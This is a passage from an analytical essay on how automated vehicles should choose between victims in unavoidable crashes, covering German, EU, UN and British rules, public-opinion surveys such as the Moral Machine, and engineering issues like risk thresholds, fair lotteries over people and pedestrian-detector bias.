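Rule 5 is close to the prevention rule. Designers must prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and must use the state of the art to keep critical situations, including dilemmas, from arising. The commission's examples include keeping vehicles to traffic they can handle, better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people in danger, and "intelligent" roads. The state-of-the-art standard is more useful to an engineer than Helbing and Seele's "everything possible", because an engineer can find out what the state of the art is. It also rises as the technology improves.

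Rule 7 deals with conflicts that are not genuine dilemmas. A car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person.

The commission's rule 8 conflicts with the equal-opportunity rule. The commission held that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not culpable. The commission did not think a programmer could turn such a judgement into an instruction written in advance. A lottery also has to be programmed in advance, so this reasoning counts against it as much as against a calculation. But the software will still do something when such a choice arises, and without a standard, whoever writes the code decides what it does.

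Rule 9 sets some limits on that decision. It strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, though under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission's report reconciles the two statements about numbers, which look contradictory, by distinguishing when the decision is made. Once a car is heading for particular people, nobody may sacrifice one of them to save the others. But a program that minimises casualties could be acceptable if it lowers every road user's risk equally, because it is then in everyone's interest before anybody knows who the victims will be. Taurek's islanders agreed on the route of their rescue ship for the same reason.

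On a strict reading, a rule of sparing the larger group fails the commission's test of lowering everyone's risk equally, because the rule never favours someone who always cycles alone.

The members could not agree on what to do when everyone at risk is already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. The report calls it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but it also says that the discussion had not reached a satisfactory end and calls for further study. The skidding car with one person on one side and five on the other is such a case, so the commission left open the question on which supporters and opponents of lotteries disagree most.

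### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

The German reluctance to compare numbers of victims comes in large part from a Federal Constitutional Court decision of 15 February 2006. The court struck down a provision, passed the year before, that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon and nothing else could stop it.

The court relied mainly on human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution protects. It reasoned that if the state shot down the plane, it would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects by using their deaths to save other people. The court rejected the argument from the government's side that those on board would die within minutes anyway, because a human life has the same protection however long it is likely to last. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could learn enough about events in the cabin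 in the time available. Davnall makes a similar point about how little information a car has before a collision.

The judges held, however, that shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board would not violate the hijackers' dignity, since they had created the danger and could end it. (The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government also lacked the power to use the armed forces in this way.) So the ruling does not require equal treatment regardless of conduct. That gives some support to the responsibility term in the Munich planner, although a pedestrian who crosses on a red light is far less culpable than a hijacker.

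People disagree about how far the ruling applies to cars. A law that made every car swerve into one bystander to save five people would be much like the 2005 law. But under the 2005 law, the state would have deliberately killed identifiable passengers on a plane, whereas a car's programmer spreads small risks over millions of strangers. German law already allows driving even though some people will die as a result.

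The ruling also gives only limited support to lotteries. The court objected to sacrificing passengers as a means of saving others, and choosing the victims by a fair procedure, such as a coin toss, would not have removed that objection. A lottery between two people who are both already in a car's path is easier to reconcile with the ruling, because the car isn't using either of them to save the other.

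### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

In July 2021 Germany became one of the first countries to allow driverless cars in regular traffic, within approved operating areas. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act lists what the technology must be able to do. Every such vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
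- If harm to one of several legally protected interests is unavoidable, it must take their importance into account, with human life highest.
- If the unavoidable danger is to human lives on either side, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

The Act makes rule 7 and the first sentence of rule 9 binding, but leaves out the commission's statements on offsetting victims against one another and on uninvolved people. It also omits a specific duty to prevent dilemmas. Its requirement to "avoid and reduce harm" is broader, and probably better, because it covers ordinary collisions as well as dilemmas.

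The second condition requires a car to drive into a row of parked motorcycles rather than a cyclist. It puts life first but does not otherwise specify how to compare a death with a serious injury to somebody else. If read strictly, it has the same effect as Leben's algorithm, which would save one passenger's life however many lasting injuries that caused. The Act does not specify how likely a death must be before the priority applies. If every small risk of death counted, the car's decisions would depend on almost nothing else.

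### The clause in EU law

The European Commission used very similar wording in the performance requirements annex of its 2022 regulation. When there is an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", an automated driving system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next clause forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left these clauses unchanged, so they still apply.

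The regulation does not define personal characteristics. Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, published by a law faculty in Bratislava, gives age, gender, ethnicity and disability as examples. It also concludes that a car should choose whatever causes the least injury or loss of life, which goes beyond what the regulation says. The number of people in a car's path is not a personal characteristic, so a car that always spares the larger group could comply. A car that chooses at random or follows maximin could also comply.

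The same annex recommends that the car take the vulnerability of road users into account. This is hard to reconcile with the ban if vulnerability varies from person to person. An eighty-year-old is more likely to die in a collision than a twenty-year-old, so a car that protected the more fragile of the two would in effect be weighting by age. The two clauses are compatible if vulnerability refers to types of road user, such as people on foot compared with people in cars. Even then, the motorcyclist's helmet poses a problem. It is not a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense, and a car choosing between two riders would, if it took the greater vulnerability of the one without a helmet into account, hit the one who had taken the precaution of wearing one.

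This clause also protects people outside the vehicle but not its passengers. A car that always sacrificed its passengers to save a pedestrian would comply with the clause but break the equal-opportunity rule, under which passengers and pedestrians count equally.

Here is how the texts treat four choices:

| Choice | German commission | EU regulation | Equal-opportunity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child or an adult | age must not count | age must not count | age must not count |
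| One person or five, all already in danger | members disagreed | open | a draw, with equal or weighted chances |
| A passenger or an uninvolved pedestrian | must not sacrifice the pedestrian | must not rank the pedestrian lower | both count the same |
| A pedestrian in the lane or a woman on the pavement | probably protects the woman | open | unclear whether she is in the draw |

The regulation is more specific about prevention. Besides meeting the avoidance threshold, a car must drive steadily and reduce risk when a critical situation could be about to develop, including near pedestrians and cyclists who are hidden from view. The system must also give the highest priority to protecting human life in ordinary driving, before any emergency.

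Officials have done more to explain how safe a car must be than how it should choose. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives manufacturers no guidance on the part of the annex that deals with emergencies, which includes both clauses on human life. It does discuss an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would reach ten million hours in a little under two years. Manufacturers may choose another measure if they can justify it.

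A limit on total deaths can be met even if the deaths are very unequally distributed. If the sensors were bad at recognising wheelchairs, for example, every victim could be a wheelchair user and the total could still be within the limit. The ban on weighting might not help, because nobody would have chosen to give wheelchair users less weight, and the deaths might not involve a dilemma at all.

The new rules for automated valet parking contain an example of this problem. The car must keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. The system must avoid all collisions in its path, so a manufacturer can't ignore toddlers, but the tests use an object of the specified size. An approval authority that cares about equal treatment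 should check that size before it considers trolley problems.

### Distributing risk over many trips

A group of independent experts also advised the European Commission, publishing twenty recommendations in September 2020. Their chairman was Jean-François Bonnefon, a French psychologist who had helped run the Moral Machine survey. The group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, so they proposed judging the car by how it distributes risk all the time. They would accept what it does in a crash if that follows from a continuous effort to make roads safer and to treat the different categories of road user more equally.

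The experts also wanted to correct existing inequalities. Cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else. Suppose cyclists account for 5% of the time people spend on a city's roads but 15% of the deaths, three times their share. A fleet that leaves cyclists more room on every trip could reduce that ratio without ever facing a choice between a cyclist and somebody else.

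Nagler and Helbing's equal-opportunity rule treats equality as giving each person the same weight in a decision, while the experts give some road users extra care so that their risks become less unequal. The experts' version affects far more people, since cars pass cyclists constantly and hardly ever face dilemmas. It also needs data that a single car doesn't have, because only an operator or a public authority can add up a year of near misses and check whether cyclists are still worse off.

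The recommendation only partly answers the dilemma itself. Two fleets could have the same yearly statistics even if one always hit the nearest person in a dilemma and the other drew lots to decide whom to hit. If dilemmas are as rare as they appear to be in Waymo's records, no statistic would distinguish the two fleets.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved two texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support them, and that they require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human. There are two texts because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation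 No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the global text. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't.

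Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the main safety requirements of the draft global text. The system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system must "aim to mitigate its severity". The summary mentions no rule on choosing between people and no ban on weighting them by personal characteristics.

Taken literally, though, the requirement to reduce severity would decide some of these choices. A car that must hit one pedestrian at 20 km/h or another at 30 km/h would have to choose the slower collision. It would again have to hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. If severity includes the number of people hurt, it would also have to hit one person rather than five. The requirement seems to have been written for a car with one obstacle ahead, where reducing severity just means braking, but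 its wording favours minimising harm over holding a lottery. It would leave room for a lottery only if the options were equally severe.

The duty not to cause a collision is narrower than the prevention rule. A driver who merges into the side of an automated car has caused that collision, even if the car could have moved over. An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, goes further in one respect. In the text Lexploria reproduces, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and must avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely "without causing another one". That condition protects the woman on the pavement, because the car need not avoid the pedestrian in the lane if doing so would mean hitting her.

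*ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE, would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of every collision during testing. If the automated system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the problem. Collisions after a car goes on sale would come under the rules on monitoring and the law of the country where they happen. Root-cause analyses could reveal how a car got into a dilemma, which people need to know to prevent the next one.

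The negotiators have at least discussed who counts as a road user. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed in May to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The negotiators postponed the question to a later meeting. If dogs were road users and nothing else changed, any rule that counts everyone at risk equally would put a dog and a child in the same draw, while the German commission's rule 7 would save the child.

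Guidance could still fill the gap. A document that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the November 2026 session explains how authorities should apply the UN rules, including in critical situations. The United States is preparing its own voluntary guidance, which is open for comment until July 2027. The possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash, but not the choice between victims.

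### The British safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

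Neither aim concerns who benefits, so a large gain for passengers could hide a loss for pedestrians, as it could under the EU's definition of unreasonable risk. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland did consider this in the report on which the Act builds. The table of contents published by the Scottish Law Commission includes a heading on equity in the distribution of risk, next to the responses of people who thought all three proposed safety standards were too low.

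The government asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025, as part of a plan to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The statement could include a principle on fairness between road users, but the Act doesn't require one. The comparison with a careful and competent driver doesn't provide one either, because examiners don't test learner drivers on whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, and a competent driver in an emergency usually just brakes.

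### The Moral Machine

The best-known evidence on public opinion comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan, Bonnefon and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups would die. Each session had 13 such dilemmas. The scenarios varied nine factors:

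- people or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or overweight people
- high or low social status
- lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

The researchers analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Since one side always died, respondents must have spared the younger side in about three out of four choices between young and old.

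Preferences also varied between countries. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and people in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. A rule that followed local opinion would therefore favour an executive over a homeless person more strongly in an unequal country than in an equal one. That is close to the Citizen Score that the 2017 proposal was meant to prevent.

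The respondents were volunteers who had found the website, and many were young, educated men. A larger sample does not correct that. A more basic limitation is that the dilemmas had only two answers, so a visitor who thought that age should not matter still had to choose between the child and the pensioner.

The survey's result for age is compatible with about half the respondents wanting equal treatment. Suppose half of all visitors want cars to ignore age and click at random, while the other half always spare the young. The young side then survives in 75% of choices and the old side in 25%. That gap of 50 points is almost exactly what the survey found. The share of respondents who want equal treatment could be even higher if some of them used age to break a tie instead of clicking at random.

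### When people can choose equal treatment

The American psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this directly in a study published in *Nature* in 2020. They asked similar questions but added a third answer, that the car should ignore the feature in question. Most people chose that answer for sex, age and wealth.

This fits the German and EU bans much better than the Moral Machine's headline results do. The two findings may not contradict each other, because participants answered different questions. Bigman and Gray asked about a policy, and people may endorse an impartial policy and still save the child when shown a picture of one. Equal treatment is also the answer that sounds most respectable. But legislators have to write policies, so the question about policy is more relevant to them.

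Bigman and Gray's study is good evidence for the half of the equal-opportunity rule that forbids favouring anyone for who they are, but it does not show that people want a lottery. A car can ignore age and sex by tossing a coin, giving everyone a lottery ticket, braking in its lane whoever is there, or sparing the larger group, and someone who ticks "treat them equally" has not chosen among these.

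Most people probably disagree with Nagler and Helbing about counting lives. In another study, published in 2020, Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about the classic trolley cases, with human decision-makers and no option to toss a coin. On average, 81% approved of diverting the trolley to kill one person instead of five, but only 51% approved of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. Both cases trade one life for five, so most people evidently count lives, but many, like the German court, also object to using somebody as a means.

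People are less consistent when their own safety is at stake. In 2016 Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan published six surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In later surveys, other respondents preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers, and disliked the idea of the government enforcing the sacrifice. A manufacturer that adopted the rule alone would lose customers, which is a good reason to set it by law, but the surveys also suggest that such a law would be unpopular.

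The conflict looks milder when people are asked about risk instead of certain death. In a representative survey in Germany, reported by Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl in 2024, people adjusted a car's position in pictures of ordinary traffic, where moving it away from one road user brought it closer to another. The participants did not simply minimise the chance of a collision, and they were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit others. This supports planners that share risk among road users. However, the participants were in no real danger, so people may be less willing to accept such risk on a real road.

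### Should polls decide?

In their 2018 comment on the Moral Machine, Nagler and Helbing reject a "crowd-sourced ethics approach" to deciding whom a car should spare, because a majority in a survey can't repeal the constitutional principle of equality. They also worry that politicians may feel pressured to follow such polls, and car manufacturers already pay attention to the results. They fear that changing basic principles to sell a technology more successfully could lead to "a new, digitally based feudalism".

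The argument from equality is sound for personal traits. A protected right is meant to hold even when most people would prefer otherwise, and a vote on crashes would endanger minorities such as the elderly. The argument is weaker for questions that equality leaves open. Tossing a coin between one person and five treats all six as equals, but on Parfit's view, saving the five does too. A constitutional guarantee of equality therefore doesn't determine which is right. If philosophers can't agree either, it seems reasonable to consider public opinion, provided that the survey lets people choose a random draw.

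Nagler and Helbing also can't consistently use Bigman and Gray's findings to justify treating everyone alike if they hold that polls can't justify favouring children. But the findings can be used to answer the practical objection that no public would ever accept an impartial car.

Awad and colleagues did not propose programming cars to follow the survey's results, so fear of a digital feudalism seems exaggerated as a response to the survey itself. As Nagler and Helbing acknowledge, Awad and colleagues warn against blindly following local or majority preferences. They wanted policymakers to know where the public would resist a rule, and they singled out the German commission's ban on distinguishing by age. Officials may have good reasons for the ban, but they should expect a strong reaction when a car spares an adult and kills a child.

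A government that keeps the ban can explain it before any such crash, and can do much more to protect children by other, widely accepted means. For example, a 30 km/h limit outside a school puts children's safety ahead of other people's travel time. The German and EU bans allow this because they apply only once the danger has become unavoidable.

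## Turning the rules into specifications

To follow the German and EU bans, a car's software has to detect when a danger has become unavoidable. An engineer has to define "unavoidable" and several other words that lawyers and philosophers leave open before either of the two proposed rules can be implemented.

### When harm counts as unavoidable

Harm could count as unavoidable when every path still open to the car has more than a certain probability of hurting someone. Whether it does then depends on which paths the software treats as possible. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a test at the self-driving car company nuTonomy in which a car's planner was made to register two nonexistent vehicles that suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead and crept towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could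 brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. With the 6 m/s² that the EU regulation assumes, it could have stopped in time.

The researchers limited the braking on purpose, but a manufacturer that limited it for passenger comfort would create the same false dilemma. Harm should count as unavoidable only if the hardest braking and steering physically possible for the car couldn't prevent it.

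How far ahead the software plans can also determine whether it obeys a rule. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Software that plans only a short way ahead detects no problem until the car is too close to the sign to avoid breaking the rule. The car returns to its lane in time if the software reacts as soon as the sensors detect the sign.

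Someone also has to choose the probability. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) works through an example with illustrative figures. A car is driving at 54 km/h, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step out, and some are more likely to if the car slows down, because they think it is letting them cross.

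| Car's action | Someone steps out | Collision | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.1% | 54 km/h |
| Brake gently | 1% | 1% | 48 km/h |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | none | – |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | none | – |

Gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely as doing nothing, so the prevention rule can't simply mean "slow down". If the car is allowed to accept a collision probability of 0.1%, it keeps going, because that breaks no other rule. If the limit is any lower, it has to stop or move over, depending on a separate limit on leaving its lane.

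Near the limit, a tiny change in the estimate has a large effect. At 0.09% the car drives on at full speed, and at 0.11% it stops or swerves. If the estimate wavers between these values several times a second, the plan changes just as often.

The same problem would affect a lottery. Suppose the draw starts when the estimated probability of harm on the safest path reaches 90%, and the true probability is exactly 90%. If the software estimates it ten times a second with a typical error of 5 percentage points, about half the estimates will fall below the threshold. A car that drew again each time the estimate crossed the threshold would keep changing its choice, as Winfield's robot did.

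A thermostat avoids this by using two temperatures, one to switch the heating on and another to switch it off. The draw could similarly start when the estimate reaches 90% and end only when it falls below 70%. Chance alone would push about 3 estimates in 100,000 below 70%. The car should also keep the result of the draw in case the same danger returns. Throughout, the planner should keep searching for a harmless path and take one as soon as it finds it.

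Most alarms would probably be false. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a study of ordinary drivers in which researchers used sensor thresholds to find near-crashes. Some drivers approached a queue at speed and then turned sharply into an empty turning lane. This safe manoeuvre often looked just like a near-crash in the data, so the researchers had to check videos of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm.

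Judging by Waymo's records, a dilemma arises at most once every 1.5 million miles. If the software raised a false alarm every 100,000 miles, at least 15 out of 16 alarms would be false. Letting an alarm switch the car from avoiding harm to choosing a victim would therefore be dangerous. It is safer for the car to keep minimising risk and use the draw only to break ties between the best remaining paths. The engineer then has to decide how close two risks must be to count as tied, and the typical error of the risk estimates is a sensible margin.

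### Drawing between people, not paths

A trajectory planner works with a list of paths, so the easiest lottery to program is an even draw over that list. Suppose one pedestrian is on the left and another is on the right, and whichever path the robot takes, it will hit one of them equally hard.

| Paths on the planner's list | Left pedestrian's risk of being hit, drawing over paths | The same risk, drawing over people |
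|---|---|---|
| 1 left, 1 right | 50% | 50% |
| 2 left, 1 right | 67% | 50% |
| 30 left, 10 right | 75% | 50% |

The planner might list more paths on the left because there is more room there, or because a software update made it search that side more finely. Two nearly identical paths don't give the car an additional reason to hit the same person. The draw has to be over people or groups, for example like this:

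1. Discard every path that is worse for everyone than some other path.
2. Put everyone at risk in a random order.
3. Start with the first person and keep only the paths that spare them. If no remaining path does, skip that person. Continue down the list.
4. The remaining paths all endanger the same people, so take the one with the lowest risk.

Copying a path doesn't change anyone's chance of coming first. With two people, shuffling them amounts to a coin toss. With one person against five, it is the weighted lottery, because the car spares whichever side the first person is on. An engineer who wants each group to have an equal chance has to shuffle groups instead, and so has to define a group, which is hard if one path endangers A and B and another endangers B and C.

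Step 3 also needs a cut-off for risk, since nearly every path carries some risk to everybody nearby. If a path "spares" anyone whose risk is below 5%, a person with a 4.9% risk counts as safe.

Counting people is difficult for the software. It may register two people walking arm in arm as one, and it usually can't tell whether an oncoming car holds one person or five. It may also lose track of a pedestrian who passes behind a van and then register the same person as somebody new, which gives that pedestrian two places in the draw unless the software recognises the mistake.

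### Ranking rules only in part

A draw is only one of the many instructions a robot needs. At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They organise such rules in a "rulebook".

Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the severity of the violation. A speed limit, for instance, might count the seconds the car spends above it. The rulebook then ranks some of the rules. One rule can outrank another, two can have the same rank, or the rulebook can leave their order open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

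for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that this structure covers two familiar methods. If all rules have the same rank, the designer can combine them in a weighted sum, as the Munich planner does. If each rule outranks the next, the result is a strict list like Asimov's.

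A rulebook can also show why a draw is needed when it has separate rules of equal rank against harming A and harming B. A path that hits only A does worse on one rule and better on the other than a path that hits only B, so neither path is at least as good as the other. Philosophers call this a symmetrical dilemma. The rulebook still rules out any path that is worse for both A and B.

It doesn't specify when a draw is appropriate, though. A path that breaks A's arm and a path that kills B are also incomparable under these two rules, and so are hitting one person and hitting five. The designer has to limit how unequal the harms can be for a draw to apply, and decide whether the number of people harmed matters.

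The ranking can determine who gets hurt. In the nuTonomy test, one vehicle was driving the wrong way in the car's lane and another was in the opposite lane. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. The second result fits the German commission's view that people who create a risk must not sacrifice those who don't. But avoiding fault meant a faster collision, which is hard to reconcile with giving everyone the same weight.

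### Passing a cyclist

Most conflicts between rules are far less serious. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about an automated car that comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it, and the passenger has a meeting to get to.

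With invented figures for a car that would otherwise do 40 km/h and should leave the cyclist 1.5 metres, the options look like this:

| Option | Missing from the 1.5-metre gap | Time across the line | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind for 1 km | none | none | 90 seconds |
| Pass within the lane | 0.8 m | none | none |
| Cross the line to pass | none | 5 seconds | none |

If the gap and the line both outrank time, the car stays behind the cyclist. If the gap comes first, then time, then the line, the car crosses the line. If the gap comes first and the rulebook leaves the line and time unranked, both options are acceptable, and only squeezing past the cyclist is ruled out. The regulator could stop there and let manufacturers choose. Censi and colleagues like this freedom, and quote the maxim that "good specifications specify little". But they think the ranking of safety and liability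 should come from public debate and regulation, not engineers.

A rule against collisions would rank above all of these. Crossing the line might add a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an oncoming car, and a strict ranking would keep the car behind the cyclist to avoid even that small risk. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a tolerance and treats all risks below it as equal, so that lower-ranked rules can still affect the choice.

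Another solution is to write exceptions into the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a ban on crossing a solid line with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". That exception wouldn't cover a cyclist, and "caution" would still need a numerical definition. One of the experts pointed out that British drivers may cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph, but the cyclist in the table is riding at 12 mph, so that exception wouldn't apply.

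Only one of the 18 experts, a specialist in law, said that the car should stay behind. Several others said it should cross the line, because a queue of impatient drivers is also dangerous and a car close behind makes cyclists nervous. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety must always come first and that a car may depart from the law for good reasons if safety is "fully maintained". But the experts used safety to argue for both options, so putting it first doesn't decide between them. The evidence for crossing is also weaker than it looks, because the questions in this part of the interview asked what the car would do, and only some experts added what it should do.

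The study applies the theory that automated systems should respond to the relevant human reasons. Van den Hoven, who also worked on Asimov's laws with Nagler and Helbing, helped to develop this theory. Suryana and colleagues found that experts ranked the reasons differently depending on the situation, and doubt that a fixed ranking can work.

A larger test provides some evidence for this. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. They sorted the rules into groups to make the ranking manageable, and compared their rulebook with human preferences between pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenes. The rulebook agreed with people about 81% of the time, while a typical person agreed with the majority about 84% of the time. Choosing the best order for each scene raised agreement to 85–86%, although some of that gain may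 come from fitting the order to the same answers used to measure agreement.

In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard order favoured a lane change to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. People again took responsibility into account, which the equal-opportunity rule does not do.

### People the software misses

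A fair draw can include only the people the car has detected. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps by gender and skin tone were small, at 1.19 and 0.44 points, but at night the miss rate was clearly higher for women than for men.

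The result for skin tone is less certain than the result for age. It rests on 3,513 labels from a single American collection, because the European images showed too few people with dark skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that precision in low light was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested how posture affects eight detectors, using data on almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. They were also more likely to miss people with parallel legs or straight elbows. Hidden legs and feet caused more misses than a hidden head, which matters on streets lined with parked cars.

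These gaps affect a lottery directly. Suppose a car must hit either a child or an adult, and it detects the child 70% of the time and the adult 90% of the time:

- It detects both in 63% of cases and tosses a coin.
- It detects only the adult in 27% of cases, steers away from the adult and hits the child.
- It detects only the child in 7% of cases and hits the adult.
- It detects neither in 3% of cases, and chance decides.

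Overall, it hits the child 60% of the time and the adult 40%, although the coin is fair. If the detection rates are p for the adult and q for the child, the child's risk is (1 + p − q)/2, which differs from 50% by half the gap between the two rates.

Better detectors are a much better remedy than weighting the coin. To weight it, the car would have to classify people by age, which German and EU law forbid for this purpose, and no coin can help a child whom the car hasn't detected. More accurate detectors are often fairer too. In the 2025 study, the detector Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people and also had the smallest gaps. When the detectors had to be at least 50% confident before reporting a person, Cascade R-CNN missed 8% of people, while another detector, ALFNet, missed 44%.

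Both studies tested research models on single images. A real car combines many images, often with radar or laser sensors, so it should miss far fewer people. If it missed someone in 20% of images and the misses were independent, it would miss them five times in a row in about 3 cases out of 10,000. The real rate would be higher, because whatever hides a child in one image usually hides the child in the next.

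Newer research has found related problems in face detection and driving. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) report in *WIDER-FAIR* that face detectors did notably worse on Black people's faces, which could matter for a care robot that looks for faces. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that language models driving cars can show racial and gender bias, as human drivers do, when deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian. A car makes this decision many times a day, so such a bias would affect many more people than an unfair lottery would.

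### What counts as harm

The prevention rule and the equal-opportunity rule both depend on a definition of harm. Goodall notes that a literal reading of Asimov's First Law would forbid a car from braking suddenly, because its passengers might suffer whiplash.

The medical principle "do no harm" is narrower than the First Law because it separates causing harm from failing to help. It would suit a hospital robot better, but somebody still has to decide what the robot is responsible for. A care robot that can't climb stairs has no duty to catch a patient who falls on the floor above, though it might have a duty to call for help if it hears the fall. Sometimes an omission does cause harm. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the infection that follows, even though it only failed to remove something.

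The robot also has to distinguish harms from necessary parts of its task. An incision that would be a serious injury elsewhere is a necessary part of surgery, but a nicked artery is a harm even during an operation. A list of forbidden injuries can't capture this difference, so the software needs information about which task it is doing, what the patient has agreed to and which damage the task requires.

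Danger also depends on the person. A cleaning robot that nudges a shopper's foot does no serious harm, but if it knocks away someone's walking stick, they may fall and break a hip. A robot meant to prevent harm therefore needs information about who is frail, has an allergy or is likely to be distressed. This is mostly compatible with a rule against favouring people by personal traits, provided the software uses the information to keep everyone safe but must ignore it when choosing between two people it can't both protect.

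Even a neutral-looking measure can favour some people over others. Censi and colleagues suggest a possible rule for unavoidable collisions, which is to minimise the kinetic energy the car transfers to human bodies. Chang and colleagues score collisions in a similar way. This works well when the only question is how hard to brake, but the energy grows with the victim's mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a person at 50 km/h and pushes them along with it, it transfers about 6.6 kilojoules to a 75 kg adult and 2.3 kilojoules to a 25 kg child, so a car that had to hit one of them at that speed would hit the child.

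The Munich planner uses the change in the victim's speed, which is almost the same for both, at 48 and 49 km/h. This measure avoids most of this bias, but it doesn't account for how the same blow may injure a child more severely.

Goodall considers estimating probabilities the harder technical problem in calculating a path's risk, and assigning severities the harder moral one, because a severity score puts deaths, injuries and damaged property on one scale. A lottery requires only a judgment about which harms are similar enough to choose between at random, so a few broad classes might do, such as minor, serious and fatal injuries. Sorting cases near the edge of a class would still be arbitrary.

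### Checking a random draw

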